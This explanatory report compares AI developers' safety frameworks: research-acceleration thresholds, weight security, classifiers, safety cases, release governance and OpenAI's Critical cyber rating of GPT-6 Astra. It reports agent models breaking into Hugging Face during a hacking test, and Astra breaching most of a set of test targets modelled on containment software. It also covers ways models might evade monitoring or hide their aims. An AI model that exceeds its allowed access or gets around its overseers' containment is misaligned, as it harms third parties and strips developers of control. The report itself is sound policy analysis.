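Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which requires a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18, because each year's gains multiply those of the year before.

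Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Researchers can find better algorithms, but their work doesn't make chips arrive sooner. By Anthropic's figures, if computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total. At the normal rate of threefold a year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

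Tripling that progress probably takes more than three times as much work, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Combining her assumption with Anthropic's example gives these figures:

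| Researchers' effective labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective scale-up in a year | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 9 times | Normal |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 14 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 27 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 81 times | 2 times |

Doubling researchers' output therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that progress rises with the square root of labour, and nobody knows the true relationship. If labour mattered less, so that progress rose with its cube root, doubling progress would take 27 times the labour.

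Cotra puts the requirement at roughly four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of any acceleration comes from AI. She then raises it to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. She means that researchers would do everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

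### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current two tests come from its 2026 policy, and Anthropic has revised their wording twice since February.

The April wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), compared the rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Nobody can observe that rate now that AI research tools are in use. In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be twice as fast as the fastest it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also now seem *likely* to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it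 was enough that it *could*.

Anthropic made these changes after discussing an awkward case in which good ideas are running out and progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed. AI tools make up the loss, so progress continues at the old speed. That is twice the pace there would be without AI, which would satisfy the April comparison, but an outside observer would notice no acceleration. Anthropic decided that such a case does not count, reasoning that the trend may simply continue if other factors keep slowing research as fast as AI speeds it up.

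The ruling fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If progress stays steady, models won't reach the other thresholds sooner than expected. But half of the progress at the company in the example would come from AI. If the slowdown then ended, perhaps because of a large supply of new chips, progress could double without the model gaining any new ability.

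Both July changes make the threshold harder to reach. The new comparison is still an improvement because Anthropic can check it against its own records, but Anthropic has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Research tasks and time horizons

The most direct evidence comes from giving models research work. OpenAI uses five sets of tasks, which replaced older tests that were becoming saturated or included problems no model could have solved under the test conditions. In one set, a model has to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI regards success at this as a possible early sign of research ability, because a hidden bug can waste a lot of computing time. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs, but was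 still below the indicative threshold for High.

The other tasks involve writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model within five hours on a single chip, and solving data-science competition problems. Astra did better than its predecessor at training the small model. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra can design and run a frontier-scale training project.

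METR uses a more general measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers can check.

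A rise in time horizon from one hour to 27 doesn't in itself meet a threshold for acceleration. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals would be steady progress. Progress accelerates if the intervals get shorter, and they seem to have done so. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A doubling every 3.6 months is at least 1.7 times as fast.

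The horizons get harder to measure as they get longer. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the models had nearly saturated the tasks then in use, and that METR often had to guess how long the longest ones would take people. METR's November update therefore added much longer tasks.

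*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in these guesses at human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, which helps in judging acceleration. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

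Testing models on longer tasks doesn't show whether they have the judgement that research also requires. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. A model could have a very long time horizon on checkable tasks and still be unable to replace the people who decide what to work on.

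The cause of an acceleration also matters. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models. If human researchers were mainly responsible for that advance, the acceleration would not satisfy Anthropic's second test. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

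### Surveys, code and productivity

A developer can also look at how much AI helps its own staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report included unpublished research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of employees who use the company's models.

Such surveys are easy to run, and the people who answer them know the work, but they may not know how much faster they have become. METR thought the February survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions, and pointed to earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

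The answers also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. METR (2026) distinguished the two in its own survey because when AI makes some tasks much faster, people start doing tasks that were not worth their time before. An engineer who uses AI to make charts in one hour that would have taken ten without it might report a tenfold speed-up. The company gains much less than that if nobody would have made the charts without AI.

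Measuring productivity by code output has a similar weakness. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated Anthropic's gain in researcher productivity from the growth in its code output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with the result. In one version of the calculation, where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, researchers become 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive (METR, 2026). The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if researchers write code that adds nothing to their research because coding has become fun.

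Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half the week coding, a tenfold speed-up in coding cuts a week's work to 0.55 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output unless the rest of the work also got faster.

Anthropic has described its overall research uplift as "well short of" two times, and METR notes that researchers could still be more than twice as productive. Under the square-root assumption used above, 2.5 times the labour would speed up overall progress by only about 30%. Staff can therefore report in a survey that they are more than twice as productive while the company remains far from Anthropic's threshold.

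### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The alternative is to measure the models' progress directly and then ask what caused it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

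METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores reflected, which would make its later improvement look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

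METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. The estimate of doubled progress also applies to well-specified tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at tasks that need judgement, the index may overstate the change.

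Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration will continue, which matters because Anthropic's July wording requires further acceleration to seem likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration. Davidson (2026) is less certain in *Updates from METR report*. He agrees that the finding counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out most gains from extra labour. But the shortage could still do so later, and he thinks the evidence "could go either way".

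### A gradual change and a contested date

The latest ratings show how hard it is to say when a company crosses this threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and was improving at the expected rate. METR tested the model and agreed. In August, Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

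The unpublished version of that August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

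In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Informed people therefore disagree by several months about when Anthropic crosses the threshold, even though they are looking at much the same trend.

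Better data would shorten this disagreement but probably not end it. If METR's range keeps the same proportions, Anthropic could be confident that it had passed the threshold of two only once the central estimate reached about 2.5, and could rule this out only while the estimate was below about 1.4. A developer that must rule out a crossing would therefore act when the estimate was near 1.4, while one that waits for proof would act near 2.5, after months of faster progress.

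OpenAI's most recent published result is further from its threshold than Anthropic's. In September, Astra was below the indicative threshold for High, even though OpenAI had rated it Critical for cybersecurity. This doesn't show that OpenAI's models are worse at research than Anthropic's, because OpenAI compared a model's score on a set of debugging tasks with a preset threshold, while Anthropic judged the speed of its whole research effort.

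A model can also speed up research without being released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, and did not plan to release it. Outsiders can't test such a model as they can a public one, or measure what it does inside the company that built it.

For this reason, the developer largely judges its own speed. Google defends using its own progress as evidence by saying that it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't address the company's interest in the result. A developer may want investors to believe that its research is accelerating, and may also want to avoid the safeguards triggered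 by crossing the threshold. The developer also chooses the baseline. Anthropic rewrote its definition in July, four months before telling investors that it might soon meet that definition.

METR's work at Anthropic is a partial remedy, because outsiders saw internal data and could publish their conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without them readers can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

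## What safeguards each level calls for

Once a model reaches a given capability level, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic call for much the same kinds of protection. They disagree more about how strong each protection must be and whether it must be in place before outsiders use the model or while the company is still training it.

### Four families of safeguard

The most familiar safeguards limit what users can get from a model. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones), and monitors accounts for misuse. OpenAI treats these measures as support for two claims. The first is that users can't get the dangerous help at all, and the second is that some may get it, but the company will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The second claim suits fraud better than weapons, because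 a fraudster needs many victims, which gives the company time to notice, while someone making a weapon might need only a few good answers.

A filter strict enough to stop that person will also block some vaccine researchers. Developers therefore offer vetted access, in which they check customers' identities and lift some limits for those they trust. The safety of this arrangement depends on how reliable the identity checks are. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

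Other safeguards depend on keeping a model's weights secure, because a filter on the company's servers doesn't apply to a stolen copy. OpenAI encrypts the weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve that access. Google points out that such measures also guard against someone tampering with the weights and against a model copying itself outside the company.

The fourth family protects against the model's own misbehaviour. A developer can train the model to follow instructions, restrict the files and networks it can reach, have another AI system watch what it does, and require a person to approve risky actions. One argument OpenAI accepts is that the surrounding system leaves the model no means of doing serious harm. Engineers can test this without knowing the model's aims. But a tightly confined model is less useful, and the argument weakens as staff give the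 model more access so it can do more work.

### How well a developer must guard the weights

Developers share a scale for protecting model weights from theft. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined the scale's five security levels by the strongest attackers each should be able to stop. Google assigns one to each of its Critical Capability Levels and adds its own level, 2+. Anthropic refers to the scale in its recommendations for the whole industry.

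| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rows that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None directly |
| 2+ (Google's addition) | As level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | Google's levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google's level for accelerated AI research |
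| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google's level for automated AI research; Anthropic's recommendations for new weapons and automated research |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

At level 2+, Google may run background checks on staff with sensitive access, keep a team that looks for insider threats, and have people on call around the clock. Level 3 may add measures that prevent anyone from accessing the model weights on their own. For level 4, Google mentions isolating the weights further and strengthening the data centres.

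Google recommends only 2+ for weapons because the people such a model would help most, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning is weaker if a more capable thief takes the weights and publishes or sells them, and Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google argues that automated defence and society's ability to adapt make stricter security unnecessary.

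Google is more concerned about theft when a model can do AI research, because a thief could use the model to develop other dangerous capabilities. Even so, it recommends security level 3 for models that accelerate research and reserves level 4 for models that fully automate it. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's wider systems, so a thief who had only the weights would gain less.

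Anthropic's recommendations are stricter about weapons, though they concern a different threat. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, because that row covers well-resourced teams who might be able to steal a model. For known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft but doesn't specify a RAND level.

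Neither company has promised to meet these levels in all circumstances. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Google may accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI doesn't use the RAND scale in its table. Its High standard for security lists practices such as multi-factor authentication, regular outside audits and having staff respond to incidents at any hour.

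### When the duties start

A developer can install a filter on the day it releases a model, but a thief can take the weights before that. OpenAI therefore requires security earlier than protections against misuse:

| OpenAI's row | Security for the weights | Protections against misuse | Protections against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | During development | Before outside release | None in this row |
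| Cybersecurity, High | During development | Before outside release | Before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement, High | During development | None in this row | None in this row |
| Critical, any domain | During development | During development | During development |

Cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating restricts OpenAI's own use of a model. This is because a model good at hacking might get around the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and contain it, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk.

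The self-improvement row is harder to defend. A model at High in this domain by definition helps OpenAI's researchers a great deal, so most of its influence comes from internal use, yet the row requires only security safeguards. The misalignment report that OpenAI lists as a "potential response" for any model at High may address the risks of internal use.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 framework doesn't specify them. In all three domains, its first instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

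When a model reaches one of Google's levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google requires protections such as filters and account checks only before outside release, not before internal use or further development. It considers its existing background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For AI research and misalignment, where a model can do damage without being released, for example while writing code for its successor, Google also requires protections before "high-risk" internal use.

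Anthropic goes furthest in guarding against insiders, at least in what it recommends. It thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. It says the controls should restrain the chief executive too.

OpenAI added another set of duties in 2026. The safeguards that OpenAI published in November depend on how the company is using a frontier model, and apply without waiting for a High or Critical rating. 日本時事新聞 describes three stages:

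- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet and monitors all its output. A central system can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- For internal use, the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff messages. It first has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it. OpenAI also applies the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that the public version will have.
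- For outside release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, including tests by outside organisations for the most capable models. It continues to look for misuse afterwards, partly by comparing activity across accounts.

OpenAI calls the move from the first stage to the second a major change in the danger. This makes sense because a model in internal use can affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products, and duties that begin at release would come too late to prevent that. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry, warning that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

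### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, in use since the company released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, show how a row of the table works in practice. Anthropic's March 2025 policy divided them into two standards. The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability, and the security standard required the model's weights to be highly protected against thieves not working for a state. The ASL-2 protections on earlier models aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers.

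Anthropic relied mainly on Constitutional Classifiers to meet the deployment standard. It trains these filters on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests, generated from a written set of rules. The filters check conversations as they happen, and at ASL-3 they targeted a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Trusted users could get exemptions. For security, Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

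Anthropic had published test results for the first classifiers a few months earlier. It ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

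A success rate of 4.4% is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how safe the whole system is. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and one successful answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why Anthropic combines the filters with monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and intelligence about new threats. The most important measure is how much useful help a determined person can get before the company stops them, which a rate per attempt doesn't show.

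Anthropic has kept these protections since. In its current policy, it promises to "maintain or improve" them for models that can help with known weapons, with filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that can replace scarce weapons specialists, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

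Safeguards use computing power, now before release as well as after. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing tied to safety monitoring at OpenAI at 20% during development. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests by mistake. A refusal rate averaged over all conversations can hide this problem, because biologists make up a small share of users but receive most of the mistaken refusals.

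### Lists of controls and arguments for safety

A table can list safeguards for a developer to install or set a result for the developer to achieve. OpenAI lists security practices, and an auditor can check most of them one by one. But a company could follow all of them and still be vulnerable to an attack that OpenAI didn't foresee.

Anthropic's recommendations now mostly follow the second approach. For known weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. The argument also has to cover well-resourced groups for new weapons, and teams backed by leading states for automated research. Anthropic suggests measures that will probably be necessary at each stage, but a developer may choose others if it can show that they work.

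Much therefore depends on the argument, so developers have had to decide what a good one contains. OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report. Its staff first identify the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, then match each one with safeguards. For every safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. The report also includes an estimate of the residual risk and any important limitations. For a model that could coach novices, one entry might match requests for help with a failed experiment to a filter, and state what share of those requests the filter must catch in testing.

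In 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier before-and-after scoring, which it now calls flawed, with this method. A lower score with safeguards in place mainly showed that the model refused direct requests, and was little evidence of whether the refusals would hold against someone trying to get past them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A list of safeguards with test scores is part of the evidence, but the case must also include the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, so that a reviewer can find any step that fails. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and a simpler assessment of residual risk for its lower Tracked Capability Levels. In both, Google may consider how widely it will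 release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what protections other companies' models have. It may revise the safety case if it learns something new from monitoring the model after release.

OpenAI wants to use similar arguments before release as well. In September, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

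Its guidelines try to make up for this by requiring dissent. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second person writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. This is a sensible way to review evidence that may be incomplete, although everyone involved works for the company that wants to train the model.

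*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to share their safety cases. It also urged governments to consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

### Whether "sufficiently minimize" is a standard

OpenAI requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected soon after the framework appeared that this sets no level of assurance. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he points out that the phrase would fit any dangerous capability at any level, so it doesn't specify what High requires. OpenAI lists claims a company might make and tests that might support them, but doesn't say how strong the results must be. He also wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expects to withstand and those it doesn't, and to publish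 the results of security tests.

Critics with a more general distrust of company judgement want lists of required safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, follows the model of nuclear facilities, which officials sort into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the proposal, government agencies would write an equivalent scale for AI within six months, and independent examiners would check that companies follow it.

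The usual objection to fixed lists of safeguards is that they age badly, and the record supports it. In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and said that reaching it would require ASL-4 protections, which the company hadn't yet worked out. It later stopped trying to define future safety levels in advance. OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems in 2026, little more than a year after it published its security practices. Google expects the measures behind each of its security levels to change substantially. The objection is weaker for ordinary security measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which were good practice long before these tables existed. A developer could promise those with little risk of regret.

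But the reply doesn't answer Stein-Perlman, because a company can promise a level of assurance without committing to particular controls. For example, it can promise that a criminal gang is unlikely to steal the weights, and go on promising this even though better technology may replace a control such as requiring two people to approve every copy. RAND's levels are defined by results of this kind, and Google follows their goals but not the specific measures that RAND suggests for reaching them. Anthropic's recommendations also name stronger opponents as models become more capable, although the word "significantly" leaves them with some of the same vagueness.

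OpenAI could defend its phrase on other grounds, since the same limit on residual risk demands more from a more dangerous model. Suppose a company will accept 10 expected deaths a year. If a model would cause 100 without safeguards, the company has to remove 90% of the risk. If a stronger model would cause 10,000, it has to remove 99.9%. The requirement can therefore get much stricter between High and Critical without a change in wording. But this defense works only if the company has set a numerical limit, and OpenAI's framework doesn't contain one. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether removing 90% of the risk is enough.

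OpenAI's procedure already requires staff to set a score that each safeguard must reach. OpenAI could partly remedy the problem by publishing those scores before it tests the safeguards, leaving out details that might help an attacker. Outsiders would then know what it meant by "sufficiently". A score that stays internal, or that staff choose after seeing the results, provides much less assurance.

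Misalignment is harder, because developers don't have a reliable score to publish. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to address a route to harm with a single claim, such as that the model consistently applies human values. Stein-Perlman objected that tests of behaviour can't give strong evidence that a model isn't hiding its aims. OpenAI has since moved some way towards his view. 日本時事新聞 reports that in a document published in November, OpenAI accepts that research doesn't yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during the research stage, and that it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Isolation is no longer practical once staff and customers start to use a model, so OpenAI then has to rely more on alignment, which it finds hardest to measure.

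## How a rating becomes a release decision

After a model is rated High or Critical, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who also answer for the company's revenue make that judgement.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, deeper studies. Next, it reads the Safeguards Report and recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants the group to keep these demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing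 the risk.

The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee and the full board have the authority to delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on each major model, so its power to stop a release depends on what they tell it.

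Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they chose to release it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need either body's approval. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

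Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, when a model set off an early warning, staff drew up a response plan for review by standing councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council can draw on more kinds of expertise than two executives can, but it may be harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

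All of these bodies depend on the staff who test the models and write the reports. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI no longer keeps that work in one team. One argument the article gives for the change is that warnings filed with a central team can end up being ignored. But spreading the work across the company may make it harder for the Safety Advisory Group to know whether the people reporting to it are free to give bad news.

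### From suspicion to a rating

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any domain, is the best-documented case of a rating leading to a release. The case began with an accident in July 2026, when other models that OpenAI was running as agents in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts suggested in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. OpenAI maintained that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had reached only High.

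OpenAI responded to the break-in before it had rated Astra. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which affected some of Astra's training.

In early August, while Astra was still in development, several days of tests and expert assessments showed a large improvement in its hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and began to tighten its protections without waiting for a firm finding.

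OpenAI first applied the new rules inside the company. It required stricter isolation for Astra, limited the networks and tools Astra could reach, and added encryption for its weights. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also recommended security controls to outside organisations that would run the riskier tests, since a test of hacking ability can itself cause a break-in.

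OpenAI had already decided to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the work. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the activity was detected.

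Many of Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had therefore put most of the safeguards in place because it suspected that Astra was Critical, before confirming it.

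### The evidence for Critical

The automated tests were the weakest part of the evidence. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort level tested, on a public benchmark that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to use the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it had learned in training.

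OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so memory can't explain the whole result.

The expert-led tests are closer to the wording of the threshold, which requires a model to work without human help. OpenAI's security experts set Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. It adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within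 12 hours.

Another internal test concerned the danger to OpenAI itself. Its 22 targets were inspired by the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain and run its models. Astra broke into ten of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI said that its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because other barriers surround it.

The main outside evidence is less conclusive. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by a security company on real, current software and devices, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement varied with difficulty:

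| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own browser test, for instance, it had switched off one of the browser's main defences. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a reader with only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra High.

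The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a long time and many assistants, and the two organisations may have different ideas of what counts as fully hardened. But OpenAI had some room to choose the lower rating and still chose the higher one, which brought stricter duties and delays. This makes the rating more believable. A Critical rating also serves as advertising for a powerful product, although the duties and delays are a large drawback.

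### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI wanted Astra's safeguards to prevent disasters such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

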